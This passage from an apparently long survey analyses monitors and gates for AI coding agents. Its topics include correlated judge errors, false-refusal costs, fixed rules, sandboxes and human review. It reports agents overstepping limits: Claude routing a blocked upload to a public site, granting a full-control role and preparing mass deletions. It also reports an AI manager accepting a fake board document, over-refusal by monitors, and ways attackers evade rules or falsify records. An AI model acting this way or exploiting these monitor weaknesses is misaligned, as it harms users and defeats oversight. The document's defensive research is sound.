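| Choosing a database | Structured | −0.82 |
| Designing an algorithm | Structured | +0.77 |

Khan and Khan conclude that the observer is most useful on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and can be harmful on structured ones. The effects varied from task to task, but these categories don't explain the variation. The paper gives an effect of +0.37 for the loop-prone group and −0.29 for the structured group, but the two loop-prone tasks average −0.06 and the two structured tasks average −0.03. Within each of these groups, the observer seemed to help on one task and do harm on the other.

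Each condition had only three runs, so much of this variation may be noise. The same model also graded the results, and Khan and Khan ran no significance tests. In several experiments the observer never intervened, yet the agent did as well as it did without an observer, or better. Khan and Khan call this a possible "presence effect" and list random variation among the explanations. They present the work as a feasibility study, and it gives more support for testing a monitor on each kind of task than for any rule about which kinds to monitor.

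A second version of the observer read the model's internal activity instead of asking it for a verdict, and had a larger average effect (0.47 compared with 0.05). Khan and Khan trained this version on only three examples of an agent going wrong for that experiment.

### An observer that helped

The best evidence for interrupting agents comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes an observer that runs in parallel with the company's coding agents. It looks for agents that ignore instructions, make changes nobody asked for, repeat themselves or keep misusing a tool, and inserts advice into their context. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the conversations with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several.

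The 90.9% recovery rate is less impressive than it looks, because a language model decided which agents had recovered and there was no comparison with agents that got no advice, many of which might have recovered too. Conversations with a single intervention also tend to be ones where the first problem didn't come back, since a recurrence could have triggered a second.

Meta also ran a 15-day randomized test with the observer switched on for half of the traffic. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. These improvements are small, but they include the effect of any false warnings the observer gave. Nanda and colleagues had required their detectors to be at least 80% precise, so up to a fifth of the flags may have been wrong. The test didn't measure whether the finished code was correct, so a false warning that led to worse code could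 have gone unnoticed.

Among the agents that didn't recover, 37% had ignored the advice. MiniMax's agent in the HotPotQA tests had the opposite problem, abandoning correct answers when a critic objected. A developer can't tell from a monitor's accuracy whether the agent will ignore the monitor or defer to it too readily.

### Does a false refusal cost only one retry?

Anthropic considers a false refusal survivable because the agent can try something else, and Codex's recovery from more than half of its refusals supports this. The HotPotQA results are also a poor guide to gates that refuse actions, because Vasudev and colleagues' critic intervened two or three times in a typical short task, whereas auto mode wrongly refuses about one harmless action in 250.

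How much those refusals cost depends on a number that neither company has published, the chance *q* that one false refusal ruins the run. With a false-alarm rate *f* and *n* harmless actions, and independent errors, the share of runs that false refusals ruin is

1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

For 500 actions at *f* = 0.004, this is 2% if *q* is 1%, and 10% if *q* is 5%. If a false refusal were as disruptive as the worst kind of correction in AppWorld, *q* would be 14% for one agent and 32% for the other, and the result would be 24% or 47%. A refusal is probably milder than those corrections, because it blocks one action without changing the agent's plan. The calculation mainly shows that false refusals can matter in an overnight job even if they do negligible harm over 20 actions.

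The retry argument works best when the refusal was a random error and the agent has another acceptable way to do the task. If the monitor refused because it lacked a fact, it will probably refuse the retry too, and a false explanation may make the agent drop a correct plan. Some tasks can only be done one way, such as when the user does want the remote branches deleted. Then the agent needs a way to ask the user, but during an overnight job there may be nobody to ask.

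## Can more judges, fixed rules or people make up for one monitor's errors?

When an agent works overnight and its only monitor makes a mistake, a second check could catch it without waking anyone. The easiest check to add is one or more extra language models, with a vote to decide what the agent may do.

Suppose three judges each get 10% of their verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err on the same actions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and paying for the two extra judges doesn't reduce the error rate.

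A gate can combine monitors' verdicts by a rule other than majority vote. The table shows the results for three independent monitors, each with auto mode's error rates at launch.

| What it takes to block an action | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone | 17% | 0.4% |
| Any one of three | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Two of three | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| All three | 43% | Almost none |

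Auto mode's two stages work like the last row, because they block an action only if both vote to block it. If the three monitors always made the same mistakes, every row would match the first.

### Nine judges, two votes

Correlated errors on a panel add up in the same way as correlated errors across one monitor's verdicts. If ρ is now the correlation between two judges' errors, and each of *n* judges has error rate *e*, the variance of the share that err is

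*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For *m* independent judges, it would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

Kohli (2026) measured values close to these in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and 100 people had already labeled each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates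 would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

A developer without labeled examples can't know which model is best, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one. But agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

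Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors will differ. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The 60% doesn't apply directly to gates, because two gates that wrongly approve an action have necessarily given the same answer. For gates, what matters is how often both are wrong about the same action.

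Shared errors also affect how a judge rates the agent it is watching. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

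### Two gates on the same actions

The studies by Kohli, Kim and Goel all used questions with short answers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates on agent actions, including 560 that a gate should block. Two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time.

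Yang also tested a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either of those judges. But the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers they are worth. If *P* is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, then

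equivalent layers = ln *P* / ln *g*.

The two Claude judges together equal about 1.3 layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), and the rules with a judge equal about 2.1. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek together equaled 1.26 layers, no better than pairs of Claude judges.

A judge's request for human review should count as a miss if nobody is there to answer it. One judge asked for review of 47 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person handles those requests and 9.8% if nobody does, as in many overnight runs. When unanswered requests count as misses, adding the fixed rules to a panel of three judges caught 17 to 28 harmful actions that the panel had missed, depending on the panel. Adding a fourth judge instead caught at most 13.

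The test favors the rules, though. Of the 560 harmful actions, 473 came from collections Yang's team had used to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 53% of the other 87, which mostly involved cloud systems and other areas they didn't cover. In a test on another team's collection, every gate missed most of the harmful actions, and the rules' errors overlapped with the judges' more than before. Yang's team also didn't test attackers who adapt to the gates, and someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that none of them matches.

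Better rules don't always improve a combination of rules and judges. An extra set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but any panel of three judges would have caught the additional harmful actions anyway. A developer therefore has to test the whole combination, because a check's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it adds.

### One false record, several judges

Judges can also fail together because they read the same false information. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had language models check payments against one of three records: the invoice, the company's vendor record or the vendor's own portal. When an attacker falsified a record, the models that read it approved the fraud and the others didn't. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored nearly all the misleading text in the test, but they too accepted a falsified record.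 A stronger judge that reads the same invoice therefore adds little protection if the invoice is false.

Zanolini proposes counting records instead of votes, so that a payment goes through only if the models that approve it have read at least two different records. With twelve small monitors, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best voting rule blocked 7.4%, while both approved about 0.1% of frauds. Under one attack, the monitors wrongly refused so many payments that only those that read the invoice still approved correct ones, so no way of combining the twelve verdicts could have handled every attack in the test. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the vendor record fixed this for the attacks Zanolini measured.

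This approach suits payments because several records show the correct account number. In the branch example, the software could look up who created each branch and when someone last used it, but the user's message is the only record of what "old branches" meant. More records can correct a monitor's factual errors, but they help much less with deciding whether the user consented, which is where auto mode made most of its mistakes.

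### Using disagreement as a signal

Disagreement among a panel of judges can show which cases need a closer look, even when the panel's vote isn't useful. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used three small models, from Meta, Mistral and Google, to judge whether coding agents had agreed to run harmful commands. The judges' estimates of how often Gemini CLI agreed ranged from 88% to 97% of runs. For Qwen Code, the estimates were 94.8%, 22.4% and 72.3%, so a researcher with only one judge could have reported any of these figures.

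The majority's estimate for Qwen Code was 71.6%, but one judge determined most of the verdicts. Meta's model flagged 94.8% of the runs and Mistral's flagged 22.4%, so they disagreed on at least 72% of them. Google's model had the deciding vote in each of those runs, and its estimate was almost the same as the majority's.

Yang and colleagues concentrated their human checks on cases where the judges disagreed. One of the researchers labeled 220 of these without seeing the votes, and the majority vote matched the human label 94% of the time. It also matched in 19 of 20 unanimous cases. But two judges occasionally outvoted one that had correctly identified an agent as plainly committed to running the command. The researchers used a fixed text rule to restore 83 such runs.

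A gate could send split verdicts to a person, but splits may be common. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 68% of the questions, and their majority was right on 63% of those.

### A manager that believed the shopkeeper

Project Vend shows how a supervising agent can adopt its subordinate's mistake. Anthropic had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop. Claudius worked alone in the first phase, and the business did poorly. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. According to The Decoder, the CEO's job was to set business goals and approve strategies.

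In one episode, a fake document stated that the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's authority to approve things. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who discussed it with Claudius and then accepted it, and everything in the shop became free. Seymour was supposed to supervise Claudius, but relied on it both to learn of the decision and to check it. A separate monitor with access to the real board's decisions would have had a better chance of spotting the fake.

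The shop became profitable in the second phase, but Anthropic had also given it newer models and more tools, so the profit doesn't show that the manager helped.

### People as the second judge

People probably make different mistakes from language models. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth four to six effective votes on the questions about sentences, roughly twice as many as the nine models were worth. This comparison favors people because the majority of human raters defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them made would not have been counted as a mistake.

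The best evidence on people who approve an agent's actions comes from Anthropic's August experiment. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command, as a permission request partway through a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also published how often each caught a command that the other missed, so readers can calculate how often both caught the command and how often neither did.

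| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. Perhaps the commands it missed looked less dangerous to people too.

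The testers also became less careful during a session, with refusals falling from about 17% to 5%. Real users might be more careful with their own files than paid testers with nothing to lose in a practice environment. The experiment included only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default.

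Anthropic's comparison of real sessions had a similar result. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged in each mode. The grading model could have made mistakes. Many users had approved some commands in advance, so in some of the "manual" sessions a person may never have seen the harmful action.

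A person may add more by reviewing a few important decisions than by approving every command. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that users do read plans.

To catch a gate's misses, someone has to look at actions it approved, most of which are harmless. They can review a sample after the run, but by then any harm will already have happened.

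### Limits that no verdict can lift

A sandbox without network access prevents an agent from deleting remote branches, even if every judge has misread the user's request. A read-only login to the server has the same effect. These limits are predictable, and an agent can't remove them by persuading a monitor.

Fixed limits apply regardless of what the user intends. If the user wants the agent to delete remote branches, a read-only login still prevents it, and the user has to delete them or give the agent more access. Fixed limits also don't prevent harm within the permitted area, such as deleting a project folder that holds the only copy of some results.

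Some rules that sound fixed still depend on a judge. Anthropic's "hard denies" apply even if the user consents, but the classifier has to detect that an upload contains private data. Blocking the network connection stops the upload whether or not the classifier detects the data.

Fixed rules could have stopped some of the actions that auto mode blocked on Anthropic's own systems. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A network rule could have stopped this, unless the agent needed the same site for ordinary work. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. A fixed cap on the permissions Claude could grant would have prevented this.

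The third case is harder. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software on a cluster) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A limit on the number of deletions might have helped, but it would also have blocked a legitimate cleanup of the same size. Telling the two apart requires interpreting what the user asked for.

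For authorized security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to judge it, and having people approve ambiguous or high-risk actions. It also recommends setting independent limits on files, networks and identities, and having the software refuse any action whose review times out.

### Reading the model's internal activity

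Some monitors read the values that the agent's model computes internally, instead of the text and actions it produces. A simple version, called a probe, is a small classifier trained on examples of these values. A probe might catch an agent whose words and actions look harmless. It also takes little extra compute, because the agent's model has already computed the values. But a developer who rents a model from another company usually can't see these values.

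Even a monitor with such different evidence can fail on the same cases as the others. Yang cites *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026), which tested seven defenses, two of them probes, against attacks on a chat model. In all fifteen pairs the researchers could measure, the defenses tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of this correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for each case's difficulty. The defenses may have had little in common beyond failing on the hardest cases, but a second check matters most in those cases.

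### Choosing a second check

| Second check | Do its errors differ from the first monitor's? | Cost | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Only partly, even if it comes from another company | One more model call per action | Its own, if it can block alone |
| A judge with a different record | Yes for facts, much less for consent | A model call and a trustworthy record | Few in Zanolini's payment test |
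| Fixed rules | Largely, in areas the rules cover | Very little per action, but people must maintain them | The same ones every time a harmless action matches |
| Sandbox or restricted login | Yes, because it doesn't depend on a verdict | Setup, and work for the user when the agent needs more access | Every legitimate action outside the limits |
| A person approving every action | Less than independence would predict in Anthropic's test | The user's time and attention | Probably few, since users reject only 3% of requests |
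| Monitor of internal activity | Possibly, but the evidence is thin | Little per action, but it needs access to the model's internals | Depends on the threshold and the training examples |

A judge's false-alarm rate can be hard to predict. Yang tested what should have been the same version of Claude Sonnet twice, under different conditions. It raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one test and on 76 in the other. A developer should therefore measure a second judge's false-alarm rate in the setup where it will run.

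Extra false alarms matter most in long runs, where an unnecessary refusal can ruin work that was going well. In a run of 500 harmless actions, adding a second, independent gate with auto mode's false-alarm rate would raise the chance of at least one false refusal from about 87% to 98%. If 20 of those actions were irreversible and the second gate checked only those, the chance would be about 88%.
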